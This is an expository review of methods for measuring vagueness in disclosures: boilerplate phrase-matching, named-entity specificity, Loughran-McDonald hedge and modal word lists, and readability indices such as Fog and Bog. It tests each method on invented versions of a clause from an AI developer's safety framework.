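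Phrase-matching cannot distinguish useful shared wording from empty shared wording. The boilerplate score would rise if every AI developer defined its biological-weapons threshold in identical words, even though this would let outsiders compare the developers' test results directly. It would also rise if every developer promised "appropriate safeguards", which would give outsiders nothing to compare.

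### Twelve documents instead of thousands

The cut-offs assume a large collection. If a researcher treats 12 safety frameworks as the reports of a single country, the 30% cut-off is 3.6 documents, so a phrase must appear in at least four. The 60% floor requires at least eight documents and the 75% ceiling discards any phrase found in nine or more, so only a phrase that appears in exactly eight frameworks counts as boilerplate.

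Developers' scores would then change for reasons unrelated to their own drafting. A phrase in nine of twelve frameworks is too common to count as boilerplate. If a thirteenth developer publishes a framework without it, the phrase's share falls from 75% to 69%. The phrase then becomes boilerplate, and the scores of the nine developers that use it can rise.

In a small sample, a 30% threshold can count phrases as boilerplate by coincidence. If each of 12 developers independently had a 15% chance of using a phrase, it would appear in four or more of their frameworks about 9% of the time, so about 90 of a thousand such phrases would pass the threshold by chance. With a thousand frameworks, almost none would. Developers are also not independent. If four firms borrowed from the same published framework, that would be enough to make its phrasing look like an industry standard.

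The example clause has no boilerplate score of its own, because the score depends on what other developers have written. The table shows what each version would score if one particular phrase, and no other, met the rule:

| Phrase that meets the rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "if a model meets" | 72% | 0% |
| "biological-weapons threshold, we will" | 72% | 81% |
| "that appropriate safeguards work" | 0% | 81% |

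In the first row, the vaguer version looks more original because its author loosened a standard formula. In the second, both versions contain the phrase, and Version 2 scores higher only because its other sentence is shorter. The third row gives the expected ranking for a good reason, but only if other developers had already adopted the vague wording. With so few documents, a researcher would learn more by listing each shared phrase beside the names of the developers that use it and reading the sentences that contain it.

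## Named entities, numbers and dates as a measure of specificity

A text that shares wording with others can be more exact than one with original wording, so researchers who want to measure detail do better to count the details themselves. Dyer and colleagues did this for whole annual reports. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) built a similar score for the risk section, which regulators had criticized. One of their examples is Eagle Materials, a building-materials company whose 2009 report warned that market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC accounting official called the warning "too broad and generic" and could not see why the risk would be unique to the company.

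### How a program finds names and dates

A named entity is a phrase that names a particular person, organization or place, or gives a time or quantity. Named-entity recognition is the task of finding these phrases and sorting them into categories. *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, which describes the CoNLL-2003 competition among programs for this task, gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". It contains an organization (U.N.), a person (Ekeus) and a place (Baghdad).

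A list of known names is not enough. No list contains every supplier of every company, and "Washington" may be a person, a city, a state or a government. Most programs therefore learn from texts in which people have already marked the entities. Hope and colleagues used the Stanford Named Entity Recognizer, which relies on a statistical model called a conditional random field. It gives each possible sequence of labels for a sentence a probability:

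p(y | x) = exp( Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x, t) ) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the sentence, y is a sequence of labels, and t runs over the words. Each fₖ equals 1 if a particular clue is present and 0 if it isn't. One clue might be "this word has a capital letter, follows 'for' and carries the label 'place'". The program learns the weight λₖ of each clue from the marked texts. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1. Because the formula includes yₜ₋₁, the label of the previous word, the program can learn that the words of "Bank of America" belong together. The program picks the most probable sequence of labels for the sentence.

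### The score and its validation

Hope and colleagues counted seven categories: people, locations, organizations, percentages, amounts of money, times and dates. Their score is

specificity = specific words or phrases in Item 1A / all words in Item 1A

with stop words left out of the denominator. To illustrate it, they contrast "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" with "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier".

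Disclosures from two real companies show the same difference. Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, named its five largest customers in its 2007 report and gave each one's share of sales for three years. An investor could look up how Volvo, one of those customers, was doing and draw a conclusion about Williams Controls. Tennant, which scored low, disclosed in 2010 that it bought some components from a single supplier but identified neither the components nor the supplier, so an investor could not do the same for Tennant.

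In a sample of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, risk sections score 5.4% on average, compared with 19% for the rest of the report and 23% for the MD&A. Hope and colleagues take the gap as consistent with the complaint that risk sections are boilerplate. But some of it must come from the subject matter, since a discussion of last year's results has to include many amounts and dates.

The 5.4% isn't comparable with the 14 items per 1,000 words that Dyer and colleagues found in risk-factor text, partly because leaving out stop words makes the denominator smaller. Hope and colleagues also interpret their average as about five specific words per 100, which suggests that they count "September 30, 2007" as three, whereas a program that counts whole entities would count it as one.

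To validate the score, senior accounting undergraduates and doctoral students rated 95 risk sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"). The average rating fell steadily from the fifth of sections with the highest computer scores to the fifth with the lowest. Across the 94 usable ratings, the correlation with the program was 0.51. This is decent agreement, but the raters were not independent of the method. Their instructions included five model sentences about competition between Google and Microsoft. The sentence rated 5 differed from the one rated 4 only in including a percentage, and the sentences rated lower had fewer names. The students had in effect learned to look for what the program counts, so their agreement is weak evidence that names and numbers make a text specific.

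Hope and colleagues also support their score with the lawsuit over Wayfair's failure to name Overstock.com as a competitor. They take the suit as a sign that investors consider a competitor's name important, although a judge dismissed the case.

### Which companies score high

Companies that spend more on research and development write slightly less specific risk sections. Hope and colleagues use this spending as a proxy for proprietary costs, the harm a company suffers when its competitors learn from its disclosures. The effect is statistically significant but small. Other things equal, a company that spends 10% of its assets on research scores about 0.12 percentage points lower than one that spends nothing, and the average score is 5.4%.

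Scores are higher for companies with more debt and more volatile share prices, and for those whose annual reports are longer and more specific elsewhere. Larger companies score slightly lower. Scores also vary by industry, averaging 7.2% for utilities and 4.3% for retailers. Together these factors explain only about a tenth of the variation. The rest may reflect how candid a company is, but it also reflects its lawyers' habits and software errors.

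### Investors and analysts

If specific text contains more information, share prices should move more when a company files it. Hope and colleagues measured the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that general market movements don't explain, over the three days around each filing. They ignored its sign because a specific disclosure can be good or bad news. They controlled for the company's size, the length of its report, the price reaction to its earnings announcement and many other factors.

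When the score was one standard deviation higher (about three percentage points), the price moved by an additional 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average move of 4%. Trading volume was about 2% higher, but this result was only marginally significant. Both effects amount to large sums for large companies, but a reader could not guess a company's score from its price reaction. Year-to-year changes in a company's score also went with changes in its price and volume reactions, which is useful evidence because it compares each company with itself.

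Amounts of money and dates contributed most to the result. The names of people, organizations and places had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A text that gains ten names can have the same score as one that gains ten dollar amounts, even though investors seem to care more about the dollar amounts.

Companies that write specifically might simply be companies whose shares react strongly to any filing. To test this, Hope and colleagues assigned each company's 2006 specificity score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required a risk section. They found no significant relation between the score and price moves, and concluded that the score was not a stand-in for a stable company trait. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the estimated effect was 0.0115 and its standard error works out at about 0.02, so the result is compatible with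 both no effect and one as large as the 0.0267 found in the main test.

The test of analysts' judgment uses valuations from Morgan Stanley, which since 2007 has required its analysts to publish three for each share: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. A wide gap between bull and bear means the analyst considers the company risky. If analysts judge risk well, their base case should miss the later price by more when the gap is wide.

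Hope and colleagues collected 627 of these sets of valuations by hand, 260 for companies in the top fifth for specificity and 367 for companies in the bottom fifth. Overall, a gap wider by 10% of the base value was followed by a miss about 1.1 percentage points larger. The relation was concentrated in the top fifth and was not significant in the bottom fifth. Gaps averaged 63% of the base value across the sample and were about 3.4 percentage points narrower in the top fifth. Hope and colleagues infer that specific risk sections help analysts understand risk. The results could also arise because some businesses are both easier to describe in concrete terms and easier to value. All the analysts worked for one bank, so their valuations are comparable, but analysts elsewhere might behave differently.

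### Experiments with readers

Experiments avoid the effects of other differences between companies because every participant reads about the same one. *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Arikan, 2021) reports that participants who read a generic warning initially reacted less strongly than those who read a specific one. A specific warning can make a risk look more serious, so it can drive investors away.

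The direction of specificity's effect on investors depends on what the details are about. Yoo and Tan (2025), in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, varied whether a risk disclosure focused on a harmful event's causes or its consequences. They defined specificity much as Hope and colleagues did, as references to named objects and quantities. Specific text about causes made participants more willing to invest, while specific text about consequences made them less willing. Yoo and Tan's explanation is that details about causes make the uncertainty seem more knowable, while details about consequences make it seem less so. A program that only counts entities would give both kinds of text the same score.

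In *Fruitless effort?* (China Journal of Accounting Research, 2025), Miao, Wang and colleagues tested specificity in risk management plans, which describe what a company is doing about a risk. Such plans are closer to a safety framework than a list of dangers is. In the first experiment, 96 MBA students at a Chinese university read the same account of an imaginary food company's risks. One group read no plan, one read a generic plan ("optimizing its food safety testing methods") and one read a plan with details such as 1,400 batches of products inspected and a 100% pass rate. The students then rated the company as an investment from 0 to 10.

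| Plan | Experiment 1 (96 students) | Experiment 2 (43 students) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06 | Not tested |
| Generic, as a block of text | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Generic, with numbered points | Not tested | 5.10 |
| Specific | 6.27 | 7.29 |

In the first experiment the specific plan was much longer than the generic one, so the second used plans of similar length. The effect of specificity was larger there, although each group had only 14 or 15 students, too few to estimate the effect well. The generic plans did no better than no plan. Half of the students in the second experiment who had read the generic plan as a block of text answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen a plan.

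According to Miao and colleagues, the students who read the specific plan in the first experiment found it easier to imagine the plan working. They did not consider the managers more competent or trustworthy, the disclosure more reliable or the company less risky. Specific details can therefore persuade readers without being a good guide to what the company will do. Kristina Demek found something similar in a dissertation experiment on how boards oversee risk. Investors thought better of a board's oversight when the disclosure was more detailed, although the two companies they compared had the same governance practices.

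The materials of the second experiment also include a statement that is specific but hard to hold the company to, that it "invested up to USD 10 million" in testing during 2022. Read literally, this gives only a maximum, so a company that spent $50,000 could truthfully write the same.

### Scoring the example clause

Version 1 of the example clause contains one entity, "30 days", in 29 words, which gives it a score of 3.4% if a program counts whole entities and keeps stop words. Version 2 contains none and scores zero. The ranking is right, but the deadline alone produces it. The table adds two hybrids, which differ from the originals only in whether they contain the words "within 30 days", and this invented sentence:

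> "On March 4, 2026, our chief scientist, Maria Lindqvist, told the Oslo Safety Forum in Norway that we hope to explore spending up to $50 million on safeguards by 2028."

| Text | Entities | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 29 | 3.4% |
| Version 1 without "within 30 days" | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| Version 2 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| Version 2 with "within 30 days" at the end | 1 | 29 | 3.4% |
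| The sentence about Oslo | 6 | 30 | 20% |

The first hybrid still requires the developer to pause deployment until two outside laboratories confirm that the safeguards work, yet it scores the same as Version 2. The second hybrid lacks the firm pause and the outside confirmation, and its deadline applies to findings that the developer "may" publish, yet it scores the same as Version 1.

The sentence about Oslo scores almost six times as high as Version 1. It contains two dates, a person, an organization, a country and an amount of money. Anyone could check whether Lindqvist gave the speech. But the developer could spend nothing on safeguards by 2028 without breaking a promise, because it said only that it hoped to explore the idea.

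Even Version 1's score depends on the list of categories. MUC-6's *Named Entity Task Definition* (1995), the rules for an early competition in extracting information from text, leaves "thirty days before the end of the year" unmarked because the phrase is relative. It also leaves out "the last 10 years", since it marks only decades that a text identifies, such as "1980s". Stanford's seven-category model, which Hope and colleagues very probably used, was trained only on texts marked up under such rules, according to the notes supplied with the software (Stanford, 2018). The model may therefore miss the deadline in Version 1, and both versions would then score zero.

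Later lists of entity types are broader. The list from BBN, an American research company, includes durations as dates, and the list in Emory NLP's *Named Entity Recognition* includes "absolute or relative dates or periods". Emory's list also has a category for plain numbers, which would include the "two" in "two outside laboratories" and double the score of Version 1 to 6.9%. A researcher who compares versions of a document therefore needs to use the same program and list for all of them.

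### Counting thresholds, actors, triggers and deadlines

The usual categories suit a company's past, which consists largely of transactions with named parties on known dates. A safety framework needs others. Software already allows for this. Stanford NLP, the research group behind the Stanford recognizer, supplies pattern files that add categories such as job titles, criminal charges and causes of death to its larger language toolkit. A researcher could write patterns for the parts of an if-then commitment:

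| Category | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "the biological-weapons threshold" | "the biological-weapons threshold" |
| Trigger | "If a model meets" | "If a model may approach" |
| Outside actor | "two outside laboratories" | None |
| Deadline | "within 30 days" | None |

Version 1 now has four items and Version 2 has two. The ranking is better because it reflects the loss of outside confirmation as well as the loss of the deadline. A dozen frameworks are too few to train a statistical tagger from scratch, so the researcher would have to write the patterns by hand or give a language model written instructions.

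Matches in each category can mislead. A threshold can have a name but no usable definition. A pattern for outside actors would match "We will inform outside laboratories of our decision", where the laboratories have no say. "We may resume deployment after 30 days" contains the same duration as Version 1, but there it limits how long the developer must wait. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to record what each actor does and which duty each deadline applies to.

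Dividing by length is also a mistake when comparing versions. Suppose a developer keeps every word of Version 1 and adds a 29-word explanation of how laboratories test safeguards. The entity score falls from 3.4% to 1.7%, although the developer has promised no less. A simple count of items is more useful, and Hope and colleagues report that their conclusions did not depend on dividing by length.

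Replacing "will pause" with "will consider pausing" would not change the count of named entities, numbers or dates. Both versions have a trigger and a threshold, but the verb states the duty, and these counts leave out verbs.

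## Counting uncertainty words, weak modals and hedges

The verbs that show how firmly an author is bound, such as "will" and "may", are easy to count. In a dictionary method, a researcher chooses a list of words that share some property, and a program counts how often they occur and divides by the document's length:

score = listed words in the document / all words in the document

The survey by Loughran and McDonald names three advantages of counting words from a list. The researcher makes no further judgments after choosing the list, the program can handle any number of documents, and other people can repeat the calculation. Choosing a list also means assuming that a word means much the same thing wherever it occurs.

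### Why general-purpose lists misread financial text

Early finance studies borrowed word lists from psychology and sociology, commonly the negative list of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested that list on 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008. They found that almost three-fourths of the words it counted as negative were not negative in a financial context. Examples include "tax", "cost", "capital", "board" and "vice", which usually appeared as part of "vice president".

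Some of these errors only add noise, but others depend on the company's industry. "Mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was among the most common negative words in drug companies' reports. A correlation between the Harvard score and share prices could therefore reflect differences between industries.

Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, found a similar problem with Diction, a commercial program. They judged that it probably misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic in annual reports and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic. "Not" and "no" made up over 45% of the pessimistic count, so a policy with many firm prohibitions would score as pessimistic.

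### How Loughran and McDonald built their lists

Loughran and McDonald built their own lists by examining every word that occurred in at least 5% of the annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and considering its most likely use in a financial document. They then added inflected forms by hand, because automatic stemming can change a word's meaning, for example by treating "odds" as a form of "odd".

The uncertainty list had 285 words, including "approximate", "contingency", "depend" and "variability". Loughran and McDonald meant it to capture imprecision in general, not only risk. For modal words, they extended the categories of a textbook on academic writing. Their 19 strong modals include "always", "must" and "will", and their 27 weak modals include "could", "might" and "possibly". They preferred long lists partly because managers could easily avoid the words on a short one.

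The lists have changed since. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*, revised in February 2024, has seven categories, the newest of which is "constraining". It gives the year each word joined or left a category, so researchers can reconstruct older versions. According to the documentation for *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald* in quanteda, a text-analysis package, the 2014 uncertainty list had 297 words. The same documentation lists 68 strong modals and no weak ones, which looks like a packaging error. A researcher using that copy would find no weak modals in any document.

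Every weak modal is also on the uncertainty list, as *News-based forecasts of macroeconomic indicators* (2018) notes, so adding the two scores counts each "may" twice.

### What the lists predict

Loughran and McDonald compared each score with the company's share return relative to the market over the four days from the filing date, and with its share volatility over the following year. They controlled for size, trading volume, industry and other factors. The third column of the table converts their estimates into the effect of a score one standard deviation higher.

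| List | Share of words in the average report | Change in four-day return | Later volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.20% | −0.13 percentage points | Higher |
| Weak modal | 0.43% | −0.13 percentage points | Higher |
| Strong modal | 0.26% | −0.16 percentage points | Higher |

All six relations are statistically significant. The effects on returns are small relative to the standard deviation of four-day returns, which is almost seven percentage points. The links to volatility are much stronger statistically.

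The result in the last row is odd because investors reacted worse to reports with more weak modals and also to reports with more strong modals. If weak modals conveyed doubt and strong modals conveyed confidence, the reactions should have been opposite. Writers may need both kinds of word to discuss the future, in which case either count partly measures how much of a report is about the future. Loughran and McDonald give some indirect support for this when they say that their lists are too closely correlated with one another to put in a single regression.

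The evidence on misconduct is also unclear. Companies that later disclosed serious weaknesses in their accounting controls had used more strong modals, but not more weak ones. Companies facing fraud suits had used slightly fewer weak modals than others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Later research offers more support for the weak-modal list. *Text analysis in financial disclosures* (2021), a review, reports that weak modals in annual reports are associated with stricter loan terms and a greater risk of a share-price crash. Lenders may well be responding to the same uncertain prospects that led managers to write "may".

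### Scoring the example clause

Version 1 of the example clause contains no weak modals, and Version 2 contains two, both "may". The ranking is right. The last column of the table below scores an invented variant that avoids the word:

> "If a model approaches the biological-weapons threshold, we will consider pausing its deployment until we judge that appropriate safeguards work. We will publish relevant findings."

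| Score | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 without "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak modals | 0 of 29 words (0%) | 2 of 26 words (7.7%) | 0 of 25 words (0%) |
| Strong modals | 2 of 29 words (6.9%) | 1 of 26 words (3.8%) | 2 of 25 words (8.0%) |

The variant scores as free of hedges as Version 1 and slightly firmer. But it doesn't require the developer to pause, drops the two laboratories and the deadline, and lets the developer decide which findings are "relevant".

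The words that weaken Version 2 are "consider", "appropriate" and "relevant". They do not appear to be on the uncertainty list or on either modal list, though anyone scoring real documents should search the current file, because the lists change between versions. Their absence from the uncertainty list makes sense, since they leave a decision to the author rather than express doubt, as do "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework and "appropriately mitigate" in Amazon's. A researcher could add such words to the list, but no list of hedges can detect that Version 2 leaves out the laboratories and the deadline, because omissions leave no words to count.

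Weighting by rarity would make matters worse. Loughran and McDonald recommend it for annual reports, using this variant of TF-IDF for each listed word:

weight = (1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the word's count in the document, a adjusts for the document's length, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. The last factor comes from the ordinary TF-IDF formula. The logarithm of tf keeps very frequent words from dominating the score. "Loss" occurs 1.79 million times in their sample and "aggravates" ten times, but "loss" is not 179,000 times as informative. The weighting also reduced the harm done by misclassified words such as "tax". But every safety framework probably contains "may", so its weight would be zero and Version 2 would score the same as Version 1.

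### Hedging a fact and hedging a promise

Consider two invented sentences from a safety framework:

> "A model may help an amateur build a biological weapon."

> "We may pause deployment."

The first hedges a factual claim, and "may" is accurate because nobody knows in advance what a model will enable an amateur to do. "Will" would be an exaggeration. The second hedges a promise, since the developer controls whether the pause happens and has not committed to it. Evidence can settle the first kind of uncertainty, but the second lasts until the developer decides.

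Annual reports contain mostly the first kind. A risk section describes things that could go wrong, and it would be misleading without words such as "could". Its share of weak modals therefore depends heavily on how many risks the company discusses. The same is true of a safety framework. Suppose a developer keeps Version 1 word for word and adds: "Such a model may help an amateur build a weapon, and its misuse could cause many deaths." The weak-modal score rises from 0% to 4.3%, although the commitment is unchanged and the reader knows more about the danger.

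Version 2 contains one hedge that is hard to classify, the "may" in "if a model may approach the threshold". It expresses doubt about the model's capability, but the developer's duty depends on that capability. In "we may publish", "may" plainly hedges a promise. A word count weights both uses equally.

### Permission, negation and conditions

"May" has several meanings, even within a single document. GMU Writing Center's *Modal Verbs* treats it as a weak prediction, ranking "may rain" below "should rain" and just above "could" or "might". But "may" can be strong when it grants permission. "Outside auditors may inspect our test records at any time" gives outsiders a right they would not otherwise have, yet it raises the weak-modal score. A program that ignores capital letters also counts the month of May as a weak modal.

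Negation can also cause miscounts. Loughran and McDonald adjust for it only near positive words, because companies often express bad news in phrases such as "did not benefit". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts hedges in AI-written text, ignores a listed word if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. That rule would still count "may" as a hedge in a prohibition such as "We may not deploy the model until two laboratories agree", because "not" comes after "may". Extending the rule to the words that follow would wrongly exclude "may" in "We may not publish every finding", where the developer is keeping its options open.

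Conditions are the most serious difficulty for safety frameworks. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, uses a list of 21 hedges that includes "if" and "whether", and subtracts words of certainty such as "undoubtedly":

uncertainty = (hedges − certainty words) / all words × 1,000

Version 1 scores 34 and Version 2 scores 115. The ranking is right again, but Version 1's entire score comes from the "if" that introduces its trigger. Counting "if" as a hedge is reasonable in a forecast, where it usually signals that the forecaster is unsure. In a commitment, "if" states when the duty applies, yet a framework with ten exact triggers would score as ten times as hedged as one of the same length with a single trigger.

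Researchers can reduce such errors by reading how their own documents use each word. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019), a study of how scholars cite books, started from an existing list of hedges and dropped "possible" and "whether" after finding many sentences in which they expressed no uncertainty. The survey by Loughran and McDonald notes that Allee and DeAngelis similarly removed "question" from the negative list before scoring conference calls with analysts. It also recommends reporting which words dominate a count, because a few usually do. In annual and quarterly filings, 25 of the 2,329 words on a negative list account for about 44% of the list's occurrences. The weak modal list has only 27 words, so a change in its score may reflect little more than a change in the use of "may" and "could".

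### Counting only the author's own commitments

A researcher can separate promises from descriptions of risk by counting only the modal verbs whose subject is "we" or the company's name. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can find these subjects. The researcher then sorts the verbs by strength, treating "must", "shall" and "will" as duties, "should" as a weaker expectation, and "may" as an option.

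Version 1 then has two duties and no options. Version 2 has one duty ("we will consider") and one option ("we may publish"). The count now excludes the "may" in "a model may approach", the added sentence about amateurs, the auditors' right to inspect and the month of May. It no longer depends on how much text about danger a framework contains.

Counting "we will consider" as a duty still overstates the commitment. A second list of verbs that commit the author to very little, such as "consider", "explore" and "aim", would reclassify it as an option, leaving Version 2 with no duties. Other errors are harder to remove. The count misses "Deployment will stop" because it has no "we", although it may be the firmest promise in the document. It also wrongly includes "We will face new threats", which is a prediction. A researcher would have to read such sentences to classify them, which is practical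 for a dozen frameworks but not for 50,000 annual reports. The count still doesn't reflect the removal of the laboratories and the deadline, so it needs to be reported alongside counts of outside actors and deadlines.

### Detecting hedges in sentences

Computational linguists have moved from listing hedge words to judging whole sentences. The CoNLL-2010 shared task was a competition to write programs that find sentences containing hedges, and researchers still use its data. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, report a new best score on its Wikipedia sentences with a model that uses both words and their parts of speech. They stress that hedges depend on context and that containing one does not make a sentence uncertain. Parts of speech help with some of the errors above, because they distinguish the month "May", a noun, from the modal verb "may".

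Research of this kind mostly concerns factual claims. "We will consider pausing deployment" expresses no doubt about any fact, so a program trained on encyclopedia articles would probably not flag it. To detect weak promises like this one, programs would need training on promises that people had marked as firm or weak.

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses a more adaptable method. The researchers gave Gemini, a language model, a sentence from a radiology report and one medical finding, and asked for only the words that expressed uncertainty about that finding. The most common answers were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215). The fifth most common was "cannot be excluded" (71), which a list of single words could not include. For a safety framework, the prompt could name one commitment and ask for the words that weaken it. Researchers could then count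 "consider" and "appropriate" in Version 2 without counting them everywhere else they occur.

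## Readability indices and the case against the Fog index

A readability index needs no list of words. It estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words, whatever the words mean. Educators first used such formulas to grade schoolbooks, and some laws set a minimum score for consumer documents. Accounting researchers most often use the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised in the early 1950s:

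Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + 100 × complex words / all words)

Complex words are those with three or more syllables, and the score is in years of schooling.

### Scoring the example clause

Version 1 has 29 words in two sentences, or 14.5 words per sentence. Three of the words (10.3%) are complex: "biological-weapons", "deployment" and "laboratories". Its score is therefore 0.4 × (14.5 + 10.3), or 9.9. Version 2 has shorter sentences, averaging 13 words, but five complex words (19.2%), because it drops "laboratories" and adds "consider", "appropriate" and "relevant". Its score is 0.4 × (13 + 19.2), or 12.9.

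If a high score is a sign of vagueness, this ranking is right. The three added words weaken the commitment, and lists of hedges miss them. But the formula counts them only because they are long. If the developer replaces "consider" with "weigh", "appropriate" with "sound" and "relevant" with "some", the clause is just as weak but scores lower than Version 1.

| Text | Words per sentence | Complex words | Fog |
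|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 14.5 | 3 of 29 | 9.9 |
| Version 2 | 13 | 5 of 26 | 12.9 |
| Version 2 with the three shorter words | 13 | 2 of 26 | 8.3 |
| "We may act as we see fit." | 7 | 0 of 7 | 2.8 |

The last sentence is the emptiest promise in the table and the easiest to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, another common index, puts it below kindergarten level:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

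The sentence has seven words of one syllable each, so its grade is −1.1. Both formulas correctly rate it as easy, since a small child could read it, but reading ease has no bearing on whether a sentence commits anyone to anything.

The usual labels for Fog scores add to the confusion, because the firm commitment is labelled "childish" (a score between 8 and 10) and the weakened one "ideal" (between 12 and 14).

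### Readability and profits

*Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) popularized the Fog index in accounting. Li wanted to know whether managers write obscurely when they have something to hide. The figures below come from Li's 2006 draft, which covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. A program removed tables and headings from each report and calculated the Fog index of the rest.

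The average report scored 19.4, and scores of 18 or more are conventionally labeled "unreadable". Wall Street Journal editorials averaged 15.2. Scores dropped after the SEC adopted rules in 1998 requiring plain English in prospectuses, but rose sharply again in 2003 and 2004.

Companies with lower earnings filed reports that were harder to read, but the difference was tiny. When earnings rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, Fog fell by about 0.05, equivalent to one word fewer in every eight sentences. Reports from companies with losses scored 0.16 higher than those from companies with profits.

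A second, more substantial finding concerned earnings persistence, which is how much of this year's profit carries over into later years. Among profitable companies, persistence was 0.05 lower after one year and 0.07 lower after two at the 75th percentile of Fog (20.2) than at the 25th (18.4). About five cents less of each additional dollar of profit therefore carried over into the following year. Accruals, the gap between reported earnings and cash received, are a standard warning sign that profits may not last, and a comparable change in them had about the same effect.

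Li suggests that managers may use difficult prose to hide that good profits are temporary. In support of this, the link between high Fog scores and short-lived profits was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from a high share price. But Fog was unrelated to the persistence of losses, even though managers with lasting losses should also want to hide how long the losses will continue. Fog also did not predict share returns over the next four years, so investors do not seem to have been fooled. Li concedes that the benefit to managers remains a puzzle.

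Temporary profits may just be harder to explain. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, considered several alternatives to deliberate obscurity. Loughran and McDonald (2023), in *Measuring Firm Complexity*, summarize one of them as the need for companies in difficulty to write longer reports to account for their losses. Siano and Wysocki found instead that the prevalence of numbers in the MD&A largely accounts for the link between readability and profitability. The index may therefore have picked up how much of the discussion was numerical, which Li did not set out to measure.

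### What the formula counts in a filing

*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) is the main criticism of the index and finds fault with both of its components. The count of complex words is misleading because the long words in annual reports are mostly ones that investors easily understand. The most frequent are "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including". About 48,000 different complex words occur in 10-Ks, but 52 common business terms make up more than a quarter of all the complex words counted.

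Technical terms may even help readers. Loughran and McDonald found that when a report used more financial jargon, share prices were less volatile after the filing and analysts' forecasts were more accurate. An analyst learns more from the exact name of a derivative than from a vague description in short words.

Sentence length is a sensible component, but programs have trouble measuring it in filings, which are full of lists, headings and abbreviations. In the example clause, if a program misses the full stop in the middle of Version 1 and reads 29 words as one sentence, the score rises from 9.9 to 15.7. Li checked his program by hand on paragraphs from ten reports and found differences under 5% in most cases. But Loughran and McDonald (2020) report in *Textual Analysis in Finance* that Bushee, Gow and Taylor later criticized the same program for systematically understating the Fog index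 of complicated documents.

Switching to another traditional formula doesn't help much, because most of them combine the same inputs. In 165,079 annual reports from 1997 to 2019, the correlation between Fog and Flesch-Kincaid was 0.96. Some researchers average six such indices to reduce error, but this does little because the indices mostly measure the same thing.

A better fix is to change which words count as complex. Kim, Wang and Zhang collected 2,028 long words that investors know, such as "acquisition" and "auditor", and treated them as having two syllables. This lowered the average score of annual reports from 19.69 to 12.96. When they controlled for filing size, the modified index was still related to later share-price volatility, but the ordinary index was not.

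### File size as a substitute

Loughran and McDonald proposed a much simpler measure, the logarithm of the size in megabytes of the complete file a company submits to the SEC. A researcher can copy the file size from the SEC's website without parsing any text. Loughran and McDonald define readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value. They report that larger files were followed by more volatile share prices, larger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts, after controlling for other variables. They did not expect the measure to work well for other kinds of document, such as news articles or press releases.

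Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, caution that a vast amount of the variation in 10-K file size over time comes from content unrelated to the text, such as HTML code and embedded PDFs. Loughran and McDonald answered in 2020 that they had chosen gross file size as their readability measure because it was easier to obtain, and that it correlated closely with the size after cleaning. This does not fully meet the objection, because even if the two sizes rank companies similarly, a change in web formatting could enlarge every company's files at once and look like a decline in readability.

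By 2023 they preferred the cleaned size, which is almost the same as a word count (the correlation is above 0.99). Length is a reasonable measure of how much a reader has to get through, but longer documents don't always have more difficult prose. Li found that the correlation between Fog and length was 0.38 across whole reports but −0.19 in the MD&A.

Fog and file size also rank the two versions of the example clause differently. As plain text, Version 1 is 191 characters and Version 2 is 180, so the weaker Version 2 is slightly more readable by file size but harder to read by Fog. A developer can also improve a document's readability by file size by deleting a commitment altogether, because that makes the file smaller.

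### The Bog index

Bonsall and colleagues wanted to measure the writing itself. They used StyleWriter, a commercial program that edits for plain English, to calculate what they call the Bog index. Wang (2022), in *NLP in Finance and Accounting (IV)*, gives its formula:

Bog = Sentence Bog + Word Bog − Pep

Sentence Bog is based on the square of the average sentence length, so long sentences raise it disproportionately. Word Bog covers difficult words and style faults such as the passive voice, jargon and hidden verbs ("make a decision" for "decide"). Pep is a deduction for features that make writing livelier. A high total means the text is hard to read.

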